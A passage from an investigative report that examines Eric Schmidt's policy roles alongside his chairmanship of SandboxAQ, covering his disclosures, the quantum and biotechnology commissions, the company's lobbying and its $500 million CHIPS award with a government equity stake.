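- **Computing:** SandboxAQ does not build quantum computers, so most of this money would go to others. But faster progress would give organizations more reason to replace their encryption, which would help sell AQtive Guard.
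- **Encryption:** SCSP proposed no budget for replacing it. It did want a new federal unit to work with NIST and the Pentagon on defenses, with a particular focus on post-quantum cryptography. SandboxAQ had already worked with both.

SCSP also wanted to move coordination of quantum policy to the vice president's office and build a quantum computer with a million qubits, its basic units of information, by 2028. Neither proposal would directly bring SandboxAQ business. The memo does not mention the company or Schmidt's interest in it, although he chaired both organizations when SCSP wrote it.

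### Where SandboxAQ's name appeared

Most of the documents that lawmakers and readers saw did not mention Schmidt's chairmanship of SandboxAQ, though it was never a secret and his website lists it.

| Document | Date | Does it name SandboxAQ? |
|---|---|---|
| Biography for the House AI hearing | March 2023 | No |
| Written testimony on AI | March 2023 | No |
| Disclosure form for the House China committee | May 2023 | Yes |
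| Senate AI Insight Forum statement | Late 2023 | No, but he says he invests in AI companies |
| The Hill article by his chief of staff | Spring 2024 | No |
| Biography for the House energy hearing | April 2025 | No |
| Written testimony on AI and energy | April 2025 | No |
| SCSP's quantum memo | 2025 | No |

The two biographies, *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* and *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, cover his years at Google, his philanthropy and SCSP. They leave out all of his current companies, so there is no sign that he singled out SandboxAQ. House witnesses disclose their positions on a separate form, so he may have told the House committees about the company there.

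The best evidence for Schmidt's side is the form he signed for the China committee two days before the hearing. It is consistent with his spokesperson's later statement that he had met all disclosure requirements. But he listed SandboxAQ only by name, in a list he described as incomplete. He did not state on the form that he chaired the company, what it sold or that the military was a customer. At the hearing that evening, the committee's chairman introduced him by his posts at Google, Alphabet and SCSP.

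### The biotechnology commission

Schmidt's official post during these years was on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022 to study what advances in biotechnology meant for defense. According to Inside Defense, congressional leaders named eight of the 12 members in March 2022 and the last four, including Schmidt, nine months later. ExecutiveGov dates the second announcement to December 30, 2022. The commission's website, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, still listed him as a commissioner in September 2026.

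Schmidt had chaired SandboxAQ for nine months when he took this post, so unlike his NSCAI post, it has overlapped with his chairmanship throughout. The post is only loosely connected to the company's business, in that a larger American biotechnology industry would give SandboxAQ's drug-discovery software more potential customers.

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology made 49 recommendations in its final report, including measures to help private companies bring American products to scale. Such a broad program could benefit SandboxAQ, but it would help many other companies more directly.

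Schmidt's other biotechnology investments were a more obvious concern. He held stakes in several biotechnology companies through the venture firm First Spark Ventures and would not have to sell them, according to a January 2023 CNBC report summarized in Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Google CEO to serve on federal biotech commission*. Industry ties were common on the commission. Its first chair, Jason Kelly, ran the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

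The commission is part of the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). The criminal conflict-of-interest law at issue in Senator Warren's letter covers the executive branch and independent agencies, so it would not normally apply to the commission's members. The commission's website lists Schmidt's name but not his companies or any recusals. Commissioners can recuse themselves without public notice, so he may have done so even though the website lists no recusals.

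Schmidt also promoted the commission's cause in the press. He and Dawn Meyerriecks, a fellow commissioner and former senior CIA official, warned in *The U.S. Can't Afford to Lose the Biotech Race with China* that the United States could lose its lead in biotechnology as it had in semiconductors. The author note discloses that Schmidt was a commissioner and ran the rocket company Relativity Space, but it does not mention SandboxAQ.

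## The quantum commission, lobbying and the $500 million federal award, 2026

In March 2026 SandboxAQ's chief executive joined a commission on quantum policy that SCSP had convened. In April the company lobbied Congress to renew the main federal quantum program. In June it won $500 million from the Commerce Department, about half the total it had raised from investors. The award pays for research on chipmaking materials, not quantum technology, so it doesn't follow directly from the company's work on quantum policy.

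### The Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy

On March 5, SCSP launched the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy, a private body set up to write a national strategy for quantum technology. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs SCSP, co-chairs the 14-member commission with two sitting senators, Republican Todd Young of Indiana and Democrat Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. The senators can put the commission's recommendations into a bill themselves.

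Jack Hidary, SandboxAQ's chief executive, has one of the other seats. The company has therefore been given a say in a proposed strategy for its own industry by a nonprofit that its chairman leads and funds.

The commission's other members include the chief executive of IonQ, IBM's director of research, the head of Google Quantum AI, the directors of two national laboratories and an official from DARPA. A quantum strategy written without industry would probably be poor, and SandboxAQ is a plausible choice on its merits. IonQ, IBM and Google build quantum computers, which SandboxAQ does not, so they have reason to want the money spent differently.

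But Google is an investor in SandboxAQ, and so is IQT, the intelligence agencies' investment nonprofit, whose executive vice president of technology has a seat on the commission. Four of the 14 members, including Hidary and Bajraktari, therefore work for SandboxAQ, one of its investors or Schmidt's nonprofit. They are a minority, and Google surely cares more about its own quantum program than about its stake in SandboxAQ.

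SCSP's launch announcement identifies Hidary as SandboxAQ's chief executive but does not mention Schmidt. SandboxAQ's own notice of the appointment names SCSP as the convener but does not say that the two organizations share a chairman (SandboxAQ, 2026). Both of Schmidt's posts were public elsewhere, but either notice could have disclosed the link in one sentence.

The commission covers three subjects: the industrial base, including hardware and supply chains; algorithms and information security; and the combination of quantum and ordinary computing. The third includes finding near-term uses, which suits a company like SandboxAQ that already sells sensors and software. SCSP promised a final report but gave no date, and it is unclear whether one has been published.

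### What SandboxAQ asked of Congress

On April 28, SandboxAQ (2026) wrote to the House Science Committee to support renewing the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018. Lloyd Dabbs, the company's head of public sector business, signed the letter.

In the letter, he called the competition with "strategic adversaries such as China" unprecedented and said that other countries were speeding up their investment just as quantum products were nearing use. He wrote that the advantage would go to whoever first used the technology at scale rather than whoever published first. He gave no figures for Chinese spending or progress. His emphasis on use over research also favors a company with products to sell.

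Dabbs listed four federal projects as evidence of what the program makes possible: the encryption work for DISA, the navigation work for the Air Force, a partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology) to prepare quantum sensors for military use, and a search for new defense materials for an Army research command. The letter overstates the quantum element in some of this work. It describes AQtive Guard partly as "quantum-enhanced sensing," although the product is software that finds weak encryption.

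The company made three requests:

1. Congress should set clear funding levels for quantum research through fiscal 2030, with explicit budget authority for moving technology from the laboratory into use.
2. It should name priority applications, particularly quantum sensing, quantum simulation and post-quantum cryptography, and give agencies a way to buy them as they become ready.
3. It should give formal status to the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry group, and to the bodies that coordinate quantum work across agencies.

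The second request is the most self-interested, because the three priorities match SandboxAQ's navigation, simulation and cybersecurity businesses. SCSP had also asked for sensing funding and a focus on post-quantum cryptography in its 2025 memo, but this time the committee could see from the letterhead who stood to gain.

SandboxAQ has also spent $450,000 on federal lobbying since 2023, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government. The group's profile of Schmidt cites his wealth as of July 31, 2026, so the total covers about three and a half years, or roughly $125,000 a year. The profile contains mistakes elsewhere, such as placing Schmidt's chairmanship of NSCAI under President Biden when it began under President Trump.

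ProPublica's *Lobbying by SB Technology, Inc. (SandBoxAQ)*, which draws on disclosures to Congress, confirms the lobbying but not the total, because it gives no amounts. It lists the subject as quantum and AI technologies, including "cryptography security solutions." The three lobbyists it names had worked for Kevin McCarthy, later the House speaker, for Senator Max Baucus, and for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing.

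### The executive orders on quantum technology and encryption

On June 22 the White House issued two executive orders in SandboxAQ's fields, and the company welcomed both the same day. SandboxAQ (2026) supported Executive Order 14409, which makes post-quantum cryptography a higher security priority. Executive Order 14411 directs agencies to speed up the commercial use of quantum computing, communications and sensing. Leichenauer (2026), the company's vice president of engineering, called it "a flagship moment for the sector" in *Why Quantum + AI Became a National Imperative* and asked for coordinated investment in cryptography, computing, data and applications.

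SandboxAQ works in most of those areas. Its reaction shows that it expected to benefit from the orders, but not that it helped write them.

### What the $500 million is for

The Commerce Department's CHIPS Research and Development Office, which is part of NIST, announced the award on June 17. The money comes from the CHIPS and Science Act. SandboxAQ has to find materials that chip factories could use in place of scarce, foreign-controlled or harmful ones, in four programs:

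- **PFAS replacements.** PFAS are long-lasting "forever chemicals" that chipmakers use as coolants, lubricants and coatings. SandboxAQ will look for substitutes and for ways to break PFAS down where no substitute works.
- **Catalysts.** These speed up the reactions that make very pure gases for chipmaking and that clean up the exhaust afterward.
- **Magnets without rare earths.** Pumps, motors and chip-printing machines all contain permanent magnets, and the strongest usually need neodymium, a rare earth metal.
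- **Batteries.** Factories need backup power because an interruption of a few minutes can ruin chips. The aim is a battery that does not depend on imported lithium or cobalt.

SandboxAQ will start with computer simulations of how atoms and electrons behave. These simulations are accurate but too slow to cover millions of candidates, so the company uses their results to train its large quantitative models, which make similar predictions much faster. Laboratories then test the most promising candidates, and manufacturers would produce the ones that work.

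The case for the magnet program is based on China's control of the production of neodymium-based permanent magnets. NIST puts China's share at more than 90 percent of world production, counting magnets for every use, not only those in chipmaking equipment. A senior Commerce official told Stephen Nellis of Reuters that the worry was whether equipment makers could get enough magnets.

SandboxAQ (2026) cites earlier work for some of these programs in its own announcement: published papers on catalysts and on breaking down PFAS, and an existing AI model for batteries. It cites no earlier work on magnets, where the argument about China is strongest.

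Part of the award will also go to "foundational investment" in the company's core AI models. SandboxAQ uses the same kind of model in drug discovery, so improvements could help it serve customers outside the chip industry. The funding rules exclude general AI work unrelated to microelectronics, which should limit how broadly the company can spend the money. Neither announcement gives the amounts for the models or for each of the four programs.

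### The government's stake and the payments

In return the department receives a minority stake. Hidary told Nellis that the stake carries no votes or board seat, and he would not say how large it is. The company and a Commerce official said that if the research succeeds, SandboxAQ will license the formulas to manufacturers and pay the department a royalty, but neither gave a rate.

The size of the government's stake matters to Schmidt as well as to taxpayers, because the existing owners gain more if the stake is smaller. If the department received $500 million of new shares at the company's 2025 valuation, it would own about 8 percent. The deal would then resemble an ordinary investment, leaving Schmidt and the other owners with a smaller share of a richer company. If the department received only 2 percent, worth about $125 million, SandboxAQ would get the other $375 million without giving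 up shares for it, though it would still have to do the research and pay any royalties.

More is known about what several quantum computing companies gave up in return for funding from the same office. In May 2026, the department signed letters of intent with nine companies for a total of $2.01 billion, including $1 billion for IBM and $375 million for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, according to Manufacturing Dive. It finalized five of those awards on September 8, according to Hsiao's *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (2026). A sixth, worth up to $100 million, followed in November, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing* (2026).

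*CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that three of the quantum companies gave the government shares worth the full amount of their awards, and that about half of their cash depends on milestones. It bases this on the companies' filings with the securities regulator.

| | SandboxAQ | D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $500 million | Up to $100 million each |
| Final agreement | June 17, 2026 | September 8, 2026 |
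| Government's shares | Non-voting, value undisclosed | Worth the full award |
| Payment | Schedule undisclosed | About half depends on milestones |

D-Wave (2026) told its shareholders in May that it would issue $100 million of common stock in exchange for $100 million of funding. Rigetti described a similar exchange in a filing that month, with the money spread over three years. SandboxAQ's shares do not trade publicly, so it has to disclose less, and its terms may be as strict as theirs or much more generous.

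Under the office's general rules, set out in NIST's open call for proposals, *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), a project with several phases initially receives money only for the first. Later payments depend on satisfactory work, the office's priorities and the funds available. If SandboxAQ's award follows these rules and has phases, some of the $500 million is not yet certain.

### How Commerce chose the company

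Under the same rules, an applicant first submits a white paper, which the office reviews for technical merit and for its contribution to national and economic security. The office then invites the better applicants to send a detailed technical and cost proposal. When deciding which proposals to take up first, it gives the most weight to economic and national security, in line with the administration's published strategies. It also considers whether a project duplicates other federal work and what taxpayers will get back.

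An amendment of April 20, 2026, eight weeks before SandboxAQ's award, allows the office to invest in a whole company instead of paying for a particular project. Applicants for such an investment must name their directors and major shareholders. SandboxAQ's four defined programs suggest that its award came through the project route, but neither announcement confirms this.

The office considers applications as they arrive, so companies do not bid against each other for a fixed contract. The announcements do not say when SandboxAQ applied, what other proposals the office was considering or how it settled on $500 million. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether SandboxAQ was the best choice or whether the office got a good price.

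### Objections to the award

Some objections predate the award. In May, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, called the quantum awards illegal. She argued in *Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin for Illegal Use* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) that Congress had provided the money for microelectronics research and did not want the government to take shares in the recipients. She also said there had been "zero transparency" about the selection or the terms.

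Her complaints about shares and secrecy apply fully to SandboxAQ, but her complaint that quantum computing falls outside the fund's purpose applies less, because the company's projects concern chipmaking. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) had already objected in December that the office was behaving like a venture capital fund, which they said might attract start-ups but would put off the leading chip companies.

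The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the SandboxAQ deal directly the week after the announcement. It argued that:

- SandboxAQ did not need public money, since it had raised more than $1 billion and had Nvidia and Google among its backers;
- a government that owns shares in one company has a reason to favor it over rivals;
- the company or its private backers should keep the royalties, as a return on their own money and risk;
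- Congress had never clearly authorized the department to become a shareholder or collect royalties.

The first argument is strong if SandboxAQ would have done the research anyway. But its earlier work was mainly in other fields, and private investors might not fund a PFAS substitute whose benefits go largely to chipmakers and the public. Cato also wrote that the deal put the government into the company's boardroom, but the stake carries no votes and no board seat.

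The Commerce Department says the research will reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and that the stake "enhances the benefit to the U.S. taxpayer." It bases its legal authority on its power to make other transaction agreements on terms it considers appropriate. A court may never rule on whether that power extends to taking shares. According to PYMNTS's *Questions Raised Over Administration Plans for Quantum Computing Investments* (2026), anyone suing over the quantum awards would probably have to show direct harm, and a case could take years while the government kept paying out the money.

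The Revolving Door Project objects to Schmidt's wider pattern of investing in AI while urging the government to support it. Its profile largely repeats the complaints about his time on NSCAI, but it adds a newer example. In 2026 he founded Bolt Data and Energy, which plans to build AI data centers, a year after he told Congress that the AI industry needed much more energy. His advice matches his business more closely in this case than anywhere in the record on SandboxAQ.

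The profile also mentions a lawsuit in which a former chief of staff accuses SandboxAQ's chief executive of giving investors inflated revenue figures. It treats the suit as pending and reports no ruling or response from the company, so this is one side's untested account. If true, the allegation would bear on the award because the office considers an applicant's financial health, but it does not concern what the company told Commerce.

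### Schmidt's part in the award

Schmidt's policy work is connected to SandboxAQ's award. NSCAI urged heavy federal spending on chips, and Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act the following year. The award comes from the act's research fund, which Lofgren's office puts at $11 billion.

But Congress set up that fund mainly for a national semiconductor center, chip packaging and measurement research. The Trump administration changed how it worked. In September 2025 the department invited a wide range of proposals from companies and said it might ask for shares or royalties in return, which the law firm Covington (2025) called a departure from earlier CHIPS programs. Schmidt's advice may have helped create the fund, but officials who had no part in NSCAI's work or the passage of the law decided four years later to give $500 million of it to SandboxAQ.

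Schmidt's best-documented ties to government staff are also to the Biden administration. The Revolving Door Project notes that Schmidt Futures indirectly paid the salaries of several people in Biden's White House science office. The group describes nothing similar at the Commerce Department under Trump.

No published account of the award shows Schmidt applying for it, negotiating it or speaking to officials about it. NIST's announcement does not mention him, and SandboxAQ's names him only in its list of investors, without saying he is chairman. Cato mentions him as a backer but does not accuse him of influencing the decision. Lofgren raised a specific conflict of interest over the IBM award, pointing to reports that a senior Energy Department official who used to work for IBM had helped make the decisions. Neither she nor Cato has made a comparable charge about SandboxAQ.

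Schmidt probably had a part in the deal on the company's side. A board normally has to approve issuing new shares, so as chairman he would have voted on giving the government its stake unless he recused himself. Such a vote is an ordinary duty of a director and would not mean he lobbied for the award. SandboxAQ's application and its correspondence with the Commerce Department could show whether he did. Journalists and watchdog groups can request both under the Freedom of Information Act, although the department may withhold commercial secrets.
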